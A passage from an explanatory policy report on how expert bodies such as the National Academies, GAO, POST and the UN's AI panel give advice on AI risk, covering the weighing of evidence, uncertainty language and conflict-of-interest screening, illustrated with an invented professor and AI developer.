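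But few members had a strong reason to fight for OTA. *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bruce Bimber's history of the agency, notes that OTA's role was less formal than those of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, must estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, so closing it would disrupt everyday lawmaking. Congress could close OTA and carry on much as before.

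Washington Monthly gives a different account, describing OTA as known for "bold pronouncements" and blaming its closure on "a political grudge". The missile dispute partly supports this, since OTA angered the shield's supporters without recommending anything. Packard's stated reasons were cost and duplication, though members with a grudge could have given the same ones. Either way, declining to recommend a policy didn't protect OTA from people who disliked its findings, and it wouldn't protect a panel that found a developer's safety tests unreliable.

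Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so reviving it mainly requires money and a new board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. On October 29, the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2026) announced the latest of several bills to bring it back, this time as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the new office would have to answer members' requests for technical help within 14 days. Its board would try to balance the number of full assessments requested by each party, and would publish the numbers. These provisions address the old complaints about speed and bias, though balancing the requests wouldn't show that the answers were fair. The bill has one Republican sponsor and specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot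 Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

A rival plan would build on the science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up in 2019. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a proposal from a congressional commission on biotechnology, would write that team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The team's duties would include evaluating policy options, which critics say GAO's reports rarely do.

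### The honest broker and inductive risk

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. named OTA's style of advice in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles an expert can choose. A "pure scientist" publishes research and takes no interest in its use, while a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision-makers. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice to a preferred policy. An "honest broker" clarifies or widens the range of choices and leaves the decision to someone else.

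Pielke objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which experts claim only to report the science but present it so that one policy seems to follow automatically. He doesn't object to open advocacy. By this standard, a National Academies recommendation is closer to advocacy than the Academies would accept, because it narrows the choice of policies. A bare summary of evidence isn't necessarily safer, since its writers can steer readers by what they include.

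The philosopher Heather Douglas raises a deeper difficulty in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), which concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and Douglas argues that this decision should depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Richard Rudner made a similar argument in 1953. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

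Douglas answers that values enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Experts examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone who calls the borderline slides cancerous is less likely to miss a dangerous chemical, but more likely to condemn a safe one. Any probability based on the slides depends on how the experts classified the borderline ones.

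In a later book, Douglas sets a limit on this. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace evidence. An adviser should not, for example, conclude that a model is safe because they want it to be.

Pielke and Douglas agree that facts alone don't settle policy. But an honest broker is supposed to leave the value judgements to politicians, and if Douglas is right, experts have to make some of them themselves.

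### Does the model "meaningfully" help?

Suppose a panel must say whether a new model meaningfully helps a novice make a pathogen. It has the results of a hypothetical trial in which 120 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that resembles one of the steps. Five of the 60 who had only the internet succeeded, compared with 10 of the 60 who also had the model.

The success rate doubled, but by the usual test the difference isn't statistically significant, meaning chance could too easily have produced it. The panel could truthfully write either "the trial found no significant effect" or "novices with the model succeeded twice as often", but the two would leave legislators with very different impressions.

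The usual test is designed to limit false alarms, so if there were no real effect, it would wrongly indicate one at most about 5% of the time. It gives much less protection against missing a danger. If the model raised the success rate from 8% to 17%, a trial of this size would miss the increase at least seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 250 people in each group.

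The panel therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model helps enough to matter. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, such as needless restrictions on medical research, and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Warning is the better choice when the expected cost of staying silent, *p* × *M*, is greater than the expected cost of warning, (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging gives a threshold:

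*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

| How the costs compare | Warn if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A false alarm is four times as bad as a missed danger | 80% |
| Both are equally bad | 50% |
| A missed danger is nine times as bad | 10% |
| A missed danger is 99 times as bad | 1% |

Two panel members could agree that the probability is 20% and still disagree about whether to warn, because one thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed danger and the other thinks a missed danger is nine times worse. If the panel votes on the word "meaningfully", legislators can't tell whether the members disagreed about biology or about how bad each mistake would be.

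Following Jeffrey's advice, the panel could report the 20% and let legislators choose the threshold. That would be a big improvement, but Douglas's point still applies, because the 20% depends on judgments about whether the task was realistic, whether the volunteers resembled likely attackers, and how large an effect counts as help. The panel should explain these choices and show how the estimate changes under alternatives.

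The formula has limits too. With a 1% threshold, a panel might have to warn about nearly every new model, and legislators would soon stop listening. The panel should include that loss of attention in *F*, because false alarms cause it.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

A public argument about AI regulation was also about how much evidence is enough. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also wanted more research,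 more openness from developers, early-warning systems, and a plan for how policy should respond to different future conditions.

The statement took no explicit position on SB 1047. But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that calls for evidence-based policy implied that the bill wasn't based on evidence, and that many of the people making such calls were sceptical of catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the statement's date.

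*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of evidence favours delay. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can easily measure. Past safety is also a poor guide to rare disasters. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. The paper also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more evidence while the harm continued.

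Their solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. These rules produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner.

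This fits the formula above. If a registration rule turns out to be unnecessary, some companies will have done pointless paperwork, so *F* is small and the threshold is low. A mistaken ban on releasing a model could do far more harm, which justifies asking for stronger evidence. The argument is persuasive for simple registration but less so for all 15 proposed measures, because outside risk assessments and security documentation could be a real burden on a smaller developer.

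Bommasani and colleagues were already open to some process rules. They wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks and that a registry of capable models might be useful. They were more hesitant about which models the rules should cover. They saw no solid evidence for thresholds based on the computing power used in training and wanted more rigorous studies first, whereas Casper and colleagues would use such thresholds now.

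Casper and colleagues also accused five of the statement's 17 authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The statement listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations. The five were Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, and their ties included a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founding roles at firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024, the statement's website added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them.

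The complaint about disclosure is fair. Some of these roles were well known among AI researchers, but a legislator's assistant reading the statement might not have known about them. The omission doesn't show that the authors were wrong about evidence, or that their companies influenced them. Twelve other authors, whom the complaint didn't name, signed the same text.

There seems to have been no point-by-point reply, although Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and another of the statement's authors for discussions. Bommasani and 19 co-authors came closest to one in a follow-up paper in *Science* in July 2025. They cite the critique, acknowledge that people have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and disclose several company roles, including Li's and Stoica's. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani stressed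 that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging outside tests before release and protecting researchers who carry them out in good faith. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted, but the two groups still seem to disagree about how much evidence should come before stricter rules.

They may also differ over what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm. Under that definition, legislators could demand strong evidence of a catastrophic risk without waiting for the harm to occur.

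### How to write down uncertainty and dissent

A panel can avoid many of these arguments by wording its findings carefully. The best-known system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC assigns probabilities to ordinary words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. It separately states its confidence in a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

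On the pathogen question, "the model may help novices" could mean almost anything. The panel could instead write, "It is unlikely (a probability below 33%) that the model doubles a novice's chance of success, but we have low confidence in this because the only trial was small." Legislators would then know what the panel thinks and why it might be wrong. The panel could also say what would change its mind, such as a trial with 500 people.

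Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, recommends that AI researchers learn from the IPCC, whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they can't, they may describe competing interpretations, and the published record includes dissenting comments. Bommasani argues that nobody builds consensus properly for AI policy. The International AI Safety Report gathers the available evidence and notes where experts already agree, without making policy recommendations, but he doesn't think it should also take on the slow work of building agreement.

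The National Academies aim for consensus but occasionally print a dissent. In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, most of the committee concluded that smaller and lighter cars had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths on American roads in 1993. Two members thought the evidence was too uncertain to support this conclusion and explained why in an appendix. Legislators could see which claim the two members disputed and that they had still signed the rest of the report.

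## How do the National Academies screen experts for conflicts of interest?

The National Academies screen committee members under a short federal law, which resulted from a lawsuit about laboratory animals, and a longer policy of their own.

### The 1997 ruling and the law that followed

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 required any committee that a federal agency "established or utilized" for advice to hold open meetings, keep detailed minutes and release its documents. In 1975, a federal court held that the act did not apply to a National Academy of Sciences committee.

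In the 1990s, a 16-member Academy committee was revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals, with a grant from the National Institutes of Health. Federal rules required institutions that received the agency's money to follow the guide. Three animal welfare groups sued for access to the committee's closed meetings and records. They lost at first, but a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in January 1997.

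In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*, Judge Silberman (1997) relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision about a bar association committee that assessed judicial candidates. The Supreme Court had interpreted "utilized" narrowly, so that a president could ask a private group for its opinion without turning it into a federal committee. But it had also called Academy committees the model example of what the word covered, because Congress created the Academy to advise the government and public money supported it. The Academy argued that open meetings would stop members from speaking frankly. Silberman answered that an appeals court could not reject the Supreme Court's approach.

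Physics Today reported that the Academy now faced strict rules on how it chose committees, and would have to give the public its drafts and working papers. Lawmakers reversed most of this in December. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) excluded Academy committees from the definition of an advisory committee and gave them a separate section of the act. Under that section, now in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, the Academy must:

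- publish the names and short biographies of the people it intends to appoint, and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable;
- require those people to report any relevant conflicts of interest;
- make its "best efforts" to appoint nobody with a conflict, unless it promptly publishes the conflict and determines that it is unavoidable;
- make its best efforts to balance the committee fairly and to reach its own independent judgement.

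Congress did not define a conflict of interest in this section of the law, and it left the Academies to decide what balance is appropriate. They only have to make best efforts, so one member with a hidden conflict wouldn't necessarily put them in breach. The Academies can therefore change who may advise Congress on AI by rewriting their own policy.

Some members of Congress want to reopen the 1997 settlement. In April 2026, the Republican leaders of the House Science Committee (2026) suggested applying standards like those in the original act to the climate panel described earlier. They noted that only four of the panel's 36 meetings so far had been open to the public.

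### Which committees the policy covers

The Academies' current policy dates from September 7, 2021, though they have revised it since. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the Academies had already tightened their rules in 2017, after critics complained of undisclosed corporate influence.

The National Academies' policy is broader than the law in one respect, because it covers privately funded study committees as well as those working for a federal agency.

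The conflict-of-interest policy doesn't apply to roundtables and forums, committees that plan workshops, oversight boards, the governing board of the National Research Council, or the elected councils of the three academies. The National Academies have separate policies for workshop planners and oversight boards. The policy also doesn't cover peer reviewers, because they aren't committee members.

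A conflict of interest normally keeps a person off a study committee, but an oversight board member with the same conflict keeps the seat and only has to stay out of any decision it affects, which is called recusal.

The Academies revised the main policy on January 30, 2025, according to the House Science Committee's leaders, who wrote that the rules "appear to have been relaxed" and asked what had changed. The financial rules probably stayed the same. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised on January 28, defines a financial interest the same way as the 2021 policy. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers oversight boards and is dated January 30, also uses that definition.

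The criteria for a balanced committee are the part most likely to have changed. In 2021 they included diversity of race, ethnic origin, gender and sexual orientation. The 2025 policy for oversight boards instead has a "background" criterion, whose examples are age, type of employer and location. President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes ten days before the revision.

### What disqualifies an expert

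The test for a conflict, whether a committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect someone's finances, covers the expert's own investments, patents and business holdings, and those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. The finances of an organisation also count if the expert has one of these current ties to it:

- a job or business partnership;
- paid consulting, including a paid seat on a scientific advisory board;
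- work as its representative or expert witness, paid or unpaid;
- a position as an officer, director or trustee, paid or unpaid;
- research funding, with an exception for some grants.

The 2021 policy doesn't define "directly and predictably". The best guide is an example in the policy for oversight boards. A board is reviewing the plan for a study of a federal programme, and one member works for the contractor that runs the programme. The board's advice could influence the study's results, which could then affect the contractor's finances. The National Academies consider this direct and predictable enough to count as a conflict. An effect can therefore count even when it is two steps removed from the board's advice, at least when it falls on an identifiable company.

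Three kinds of interest don't count: a financial asset worth less than $15,000, a diversified mutual fund or similar investment of any value, and a research grant that an organisation awards on merit without restricting how the researcher does the work or publishes the results. Income has no minimum, so a $200 consulting fee counts.

These limits are the same for everyone, so a billionaire with $20,000 of shares in an affected company has a conflict, while a young researcher whose entire savings are $14,000 of the same shares doesn't. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), which the 2021 policy replaced, explained that the rules should not depend on how sensitive a particular person is to a given sum. This is reasonable, because staff would otherwise have to guess how much money would sway each candidate.

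The Academies may appoint someone with a conflict only if they can't find an available person with the specific expertise required and no conflict. They must publish this "unavoidable" conflict when the committee forms and again in its report. The pool of candidates depends largely on how the Academies describe the expertise. If a committee on frontier AI needs someone who has recently run safety tests inside a developer, many of the candidates will still work there or own shares. The Academies have far more people to choose from if the requirement is knowing how to design reliable tests.

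### Disclosure, bias and sponsors

Ties that don't disqualify an expert may still be relevant relationships, which the Academies publish when they announce the committee and again in its report. Most of these rules look back five years. An expert must disclose:

- past jobs, paid consulting and similar ties with an affected organisation;
- unpaid advice to an affected organisation, whether past or current;
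- ties to any organisation that has taken a public position on an issue central to the study;
- the ties of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child to an affected organisation.

An expert whose husband works at a frontier AI developer must disclose his job, but it doesn't disqualify her. If he also owns $15,000 of the company's shares, she has a conflict of interest.

Experts must also list publications and public statements from the past five years that take a position on a central issue. The form's examples include testimony, speeches, op-eds and social media posts. A prolific critic of AI companies can give representative examples of public statements instead of listing them all.

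The last question on the form covers anything else that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity. The example is an expert serving on a fuel efficiency study whose adult daughter is a vice president at a large carmaker. The daughter isn't a dependent, so the other questions don't cover her job.

Staff also use the answers to judge whether a candidate with strong views is open to changing them. The form shows what a candidate has argued, but staff cannot tell from it whether the candidate would listen to a colleague who disagreed.

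A separate rule covers the sponsor's employees, officers and directors, even if nobody stands to gain money. They may join the committee only if the law allows it, they bring unique expertise, they have no part in the sponsor's decisions or policy on the subject, and their membership wouldn't compromise the study's independence or appear to.

The National Academies don't exclude people from a study just because they receive grants from its sponsor. A computer scientist whose laboratory depends on the National Science Foundation could serve on the committee for a study that the foundation paid for. Excluding everyone in that position would remove a large share of American academics, but some of them might hesitate to criticise an agency whose money they need.

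### Screening an invented AI professor

Suppose the Academies are considering Dana Reyes, an invented computer science professor, for a study committee that must advise whether Congress should require independent tests of frontier models before companies release them. Northlake, an invented developer, would have to pay for the tests and might have to delay its products, so the report could directly and predictably affect its finances.

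| Reyes's position | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owns $12,000 of Northlake shares | Neither | The holding is below the $15,000 floor |
| Owns $40,000 of Northlake shares | Disqualifies | The holding is above the floor |
| Has $300,000 in an index fund that includes Northlake | Neither | Diversified funds don't count |
| Has agreed to do one paid day of consulting next month | Disqualifies | The tie is current, and income has no floor |
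| Did one paid day of consulting last year, with no further work agreed | Must disclose | The tie is past but less than five years old |
| Has a $500,000 Northlake grant, awarded on merit without restrictions | Neither | The exception for research grants applies |
| Has the same grant, but Northlake can block publication | Disqualifies | The exception no longer applies |
| Left a job at Northlake three years ago and kept no equity | Must disclose | The job ended within five years |
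| Left the same job but kept $40,000 of equity | Disqualifies | The equity is a current interest |
| Has an unpaid seat on Northlake's technical advisory board | Must disclose | Only paid advice disqualifies |
| Wrote an op-ed last year urging mandatory tests | Must disclose | It takes a position on the study's central question |

"Neither" means no specific rule applies, though the Academies could still use the catch-all question to publish the $12,000 holding or the grant. "Disqualifies" has an exception, since the Academies could appoint Reyes if they determined the conflict was unavoidable. The op-ed might keep Reyes off the committee if staff concluded that no evidence could change Reyes's mind about mandatory tests.

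Oddly, Reyes must disclose a single day of consulting from last year but not a current $500,000 grant. The Academies presumably exempt such grants because a company can't use them to control research if it has no say over the work or its publication. But Northlake can decline to renew the grant, and Reyes may have students whose salaries depend on it. The Academies could still not count such grants as conflicts of interest but require experts to disclose them.

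The unpaid advisory seat is easier to defend because Reyes earns nothing from it. But an unpaid directorship at Northlake would give Reyes a conflict, since a director has a duty to the company.

Reyes can also remove some conflicts before appointment. Selling the $40,000 of shares would end the current interest, and the list of relationships to disclose doesn't include past shareholdings. As written, the $15,000 floor applies to each asset, so Reyes could instead own $14,000 of shares in each of five developers, $70,000 in all, without a conflict. Staff might object under the catch-all question, but only if Reyes mentioned these holdings.

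### Private shares

The Academies designed their conflict-of-interest rules for every field they study. The $15,000 floor is easy to apply to listed shares because their prices are public. But a former employee of a private developer may hold shares or options that nobody has traded for months. Their value might be based on the company's last funding round, a recent sale by other employees, or an estimate for tax purposes. These values could differ widely, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them.

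The value of a member's shares can also change during a study. If Reyes's $12,000 of shares rose by 25%, they would reach the $15,000 floor and become a conflict. Committee members must promptly report new information in writing, so Reyes would have to report the change. In a two-year study, the shares could easily reach the floor after Reyes had helped write half the report.

Private shares are also harder to sell. Reyes could sell listed shares in a day, but a private company may not allow a sale. If it refused, Reyes would have to give up the equity, stay off the committee or ask the Academies to declare the conflict unavoidable. The simplest improvement would be to drop the floor for equity in private frontier developers, so that Reyes wouldn't have to guess its value.

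### Computing credits and access to models

AI researchers often need non-financial help from companies. A developer might give Reyes free computing credits to use its models, or let Reyes test a model before release. The form doesn't mention either.

The credits are probably research support, though the policy doesn't define that term. If so, the exception for grants applies. If Northlake awarded the credits on merit and without restrictions, they would not be a conflict and Reyes would not have to disclose them. The credits would disqualify Reyes if Northlake had to approve the resulting paper. The $15,000 floor is for financial assets, so it doesn't apply here.

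Early access is harder to classify. It may cost Northlake almost nothing, but Reyes could build a career on studying models that few other academics can use. If Northlake can withdraw the access at any time, Reyes has a reason not to annoy it. Staff could treat the access as research support, in which case a requirement that Northlake approve publications would create a conflict. But Reyes might not think of it as support. The Academies could fix this by adding a question to the form about credits, data and special access.

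### Future jobs

The 2003 policy counted a pending job application, formal or informal, as a current interest, but not the mere possibility of applying one day. The 2021 policy has no such passage. It covers current employment, but it isn't clear whether that includes a job Reyes has accepted but not started, let alone one Reyes is discussing.

The old rule was sensible and would suit AI well. Almost any AI researcher might one day work for a developer, so a rule against hoping for such a job would exclude nearly everyone and be impossible to enforce. But most people would consider it a conflict if Reyes were negotiating for a job with Northlake while helping to decide whether Northlake's tests were adequate.

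The National Academies' 2003 policy barred experts from a committee whose main purpose was to review their own work or their employer's. The 2021 definition of a conflict doesn't mention this. Suppose a committee is evaluating the leading test of whether AI models deceive their users. An expert who designed that test would have to disclose any publication defending it. Staff could still exclude the expert for bias, but the rule no longer requires them to.

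### Broad reports

The phrase "directly and predictably" becomes harder to apply as a report gets broader. Suppose Reyes works for Northlake one day a week. The job is clearly a conflict if Reyes sits on a committee deciding whether to require tests. But if the committee is describing the general state of frontier AI, nobody could easily predict how its report would affect Northlake's profits.

A company employee may be able to serve in such cases. The 2003 policy allowed someone who worked for an aerospace company to join a broad study of future space missions, and the National Academies would ordinarily treat the job as a possible source of bias. The 2021 policy omits that example, but its definition seems to allow the same result. Reyes would still have to disclose the job if Northlake had taken a public position on a central issue, and most frontier developers have taken many public positions.

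This works less well for frontier AI because so few companies build it. If a committee wrote that current safety tests were unreliable, the finding could affect Northlake without naming it. Congress might respond with a testing law that applied to only a handful of developers. The Academies should probably treat a frontier developer's employees as having a conflict on any study that assesses frontier models, even one without recommendations.

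The word "predictably" is also hard to apply. Mandatory tests would cost Northlake money, but they might hurt its smaller competitors more. If nobody can say whether Northlake would gain or lose overall, a strict reader might conclude that the effect isn't predictable and that Reyes has no conflict. That would defeat the rule's purpose, since an employee would have a reason to influence the wording either way.

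The Academies can also define conflicts too broadly. A report that recommended limits on the computing power used to train AI models could affect chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers. If owning shares in any of these companies counted as a conflict, many otherwise suitable experts would have one.

### Decisions that outsiders can't check

The screening starts with a form that experts fill in about themselves for each new committee. The form doesn't need a signature, and the Academies keep it confidential and retain it only while the activity lasts. Outsiders who want to object during the comment period see only the published biographies and disclosures.

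A dispute over climate science shows how much this screening relies on trust. On August 7, 2025, the Academies announced a fast review of whether greenhouse gases endanger public health, after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that they do. They published the review 41 days later. Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has since obtained nearly 1,500 pages of records and accuses the Academies of setting out to produce a biased review.

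The published review disclosed two unavoidable financial conflicts. Comer alleges that other members had reported current ties to organisations the work could affect, and that the Academies never published those ties. If so, the Academies may have broken their own rules, or staff may have decided that the work wouldn't affect those organisations directly and predictably. It is hard to tell which happened because the Academies have refused to hand over their staff's internal evaluations, saying they are privileged.

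The Academies' handling of bias is also hard to follow. Under an internal memo, the committee was to exclude people who had "publicly taken strong positions" that others might see as political, which is stricter than the policy. The Academies then rejected one scientist, Inez Fung, over possible bias, but used Fung as a peer reviewer. Those decisions may be consistent, since reviewers don't write the report. But Comer says other people with similar public statements joined the committee, and the Academies haven't released the documents that might explain the difference.

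The House Science Committee is having a similar argument with the Academies over the climate panel. In E&E News' *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*, a spokesperson defended the panel, saying the Academies were following their "normal, rigorous processes". In July, the committee's leaders said they would not accept broad claims of privilege, according to its *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* (2026).

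Those leaders had also asked why only financial conflicts disqualify an expert. One answer is that staff can check a shareholding against a fixed limit, whereas most experts have views on their subject. If the Academies excluded everyone who had taken a position on AI testing, they would lose many of the people who had studied it.

But AI developers would have reason to complain that the rule is unfair. Someone with a full-time job at a group campaigning to halt frontier AI would probably have no financial conflict, because it is hard to predict how a report would affect the group's donations. That person would have to disclose the job and persuade staff that they were open to other views. An academic with one paid day of consulting left at Northlake would have to finish or cancel it before joining a committee. The watchdog group POGO (2021) has the opposite concern, that the policy still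 lets in people with problematic interests and relationships.

Staff therefore have to make judgements that one side or the other will distrust. The Academies could keep the forms private and still publish a short explanation whenever they appoint someone despite a public objection. On the testing committee, for example, they could explain that Reyes's grant from Northlake came through open competition and that the company had no say over publication.

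## How do other bodies that advise on AI choose and screen their experts?

The National Academies ask outside volunteers to write their reports, so the Academies need detailed rules about the volunteers' finances. In a parliamentary office, by contrast, permanent staff often write the reports and outside experts supply information. Governments or the UN choose the experts on international panels, and the president chooses most members of the White House's science council. Legislators can compare these bodies by asking who appoints the experts, who pays, how the body handles ties to companies, who reviews the draft, and whether the body may recommend a policy.

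### Parliamentary science offices

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works for both houses of the British Parliament. A board of MPs, peers and a few outside scientists oversees the office and its choice of subjects. POST's main product is the POSTnote, a short briefing by a staff adviser or by a doctoral student on a placement of about three months. The writer reads the research and interviews people in universities, companies, government and charities. Parliament pays for the office, but research councils, charities and learned societies pay for many of the placements.

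In January 2025, POST published two POSTnotes on AI in mental healthcare, one on opportunities and the other on ethics and regulation. Outside experts review the drafts, and each note's list of contributors marks the reviewers with an asterisk. Readers can therefore see when POST asked someone it had interviewed to review the text. To find such overlap in the Academies' study of AI and work, readers would have to compare the list of reviewers with the list of presentations.

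POST doesn't make recommendations. It can interview a company's employee without giving them any say over the text, because its own writer decides what to include. This avoids much of the problem of conflicts of interest, but the writer has to know enough to notice when a source leaves something out. On frontier AI, that is hard for a doctoral student who has only three months. The student may also hope to work for one of the companies.

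The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually spends longer on a subject. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, with the Senate's consent. The appointment is for a single 15-year term, which makes the post hard for any one president to control. Congress funds the agency, and congressional committees request much of its work.

In April 2025, GAO's science team published *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, which covered energy and water use as well as risks such as unsafe systems, poor privacy and bias. The team found it difficult to make definitive statements about the risks, partly because developers do not disclose some key technical information. It gave policymakers several options, including leaving things as they are, without recommending one.

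GAO often convenes experts for a technology assessment, sometimes finding them with the National Academies' help. It asks them about any current interest that could impair their objectivity or give a company an unfair competitive advantage. It has kept experts who reported an interest when it judged that the design of the panel and the study dealt with the problem. This is looser than the Academies' rule, but GAO's experts don't write the report. If an OpenAI engineer told GAO that a safety test was reliable, the staff could also ask a critic of the test and report both answers.

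Outside experts often review GAO's technology assessments. Federal agencies also see drafts that concern them, and GAO prints any formal comments they make. Agencies can use this review to correct mistakes, but they can also press for softer wording. Sponsors of Academies studies don't get to comment on drafts.

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA, is made up of members of the parliament, most of them nominated by its committees. They choose the subjects and the parliament pays, but outside contractors write many of the studies. A team led by Karim Lekadir of the University of Barcelona wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2022) for STOA. The team described seven kinds of risk, from errors that harm patients to gaps in accountability, and set out policy options, including an "AI passport" to record how developers had built and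 tested a medical tool.

EU procurement rules require bidders to declare that they have no conflict of interest over the contract. An official in the parliament's research service is responsible for each study, but the authors alone answer for its content, and the study carries a notice that it is not the parliament's position. A study's quality therefore depends heavily on the choice of contractor. A consultancy that also works for AI companies could write a good study, but legislators would want to know who its other clients were.

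### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, published on February 3, 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Bengio's team also published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, because a yearly report was too slow for the subject.

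A small group of lead writers runs the writing team under Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to a separate advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The British government provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The experts decide the content of the AI report, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. Leaving the content to the experts is much quicker and stops a government from deleting a finding it dislikes, but governments can also more easily ignore a text they haven't approved.

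Developers take part as reviewers, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that commented on the 2025 report. Reviewing let the companies correct mistakes about their own systems, and the writers were free to reject comments that merely made a company look better.

The report lists contributors with their affiliations, so readers can see who works for a company, but not who owns shares in one or advises one for a fee. An academic with $1 million of equity in a developer would be listed the same way as an academic with none. Printing a one-line declaration of interests beside each name would fix this and take almost no effort.

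The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition warns that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, and says it is unclear whether current safeguards will work on more capable systems. Legislators could take these findings as a reason either to require better tests now or to wait until better tests exist.

Bengio also argues publicly for caution, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By the Academies' definitions, this is a bias, not a conflict of interest. The advisory panel provides some balance because the governments that nominate its members have very different AI policies, but the members only comment on the text and don't write it.

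### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly agreed to create in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the secretary-general proposed 40 people. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role, an objection that did not depend on how good the experts were.

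No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says members serve for three years, independent of any government, institution or company. This rule governs how members behave, so company employees can still serve in a personal capacity if they disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. An employee who discloses a salary and shares still has them, so legislators should check the disclosures before treating members as independent.

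The General Assembly asked for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The panel published its first, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on July 1, less than five months after its members were appointed. A fuller version is due in 2027. The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the newest models. Legislators in those countries may have no national body that can assess the models for them. But the panel also has trouble getting information. Existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

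The panel can also work faster than a yearly cycle. In September, it issued a short brief on AI agents and loss of control, discussing the Hugging Face attack. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the panel said that it was not predicting a large-scale loss of control, but that uncertainty was no evidence that the systems would stay controllable. One member, the AI safety specialist Qinghua Lu, came close to a recommendation by pointing to incident reporting and independent audits in aviation and medicine, but added that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

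The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report cover many of the same risks. Because Bengio had a part in both, their agreement gives a legislator weaker confirmation than agreement between two separately led groups would. It is still some confirmation, because the UN panel's other members come from every region and could have disagreed.

### The scientific panel under the EU AI Act

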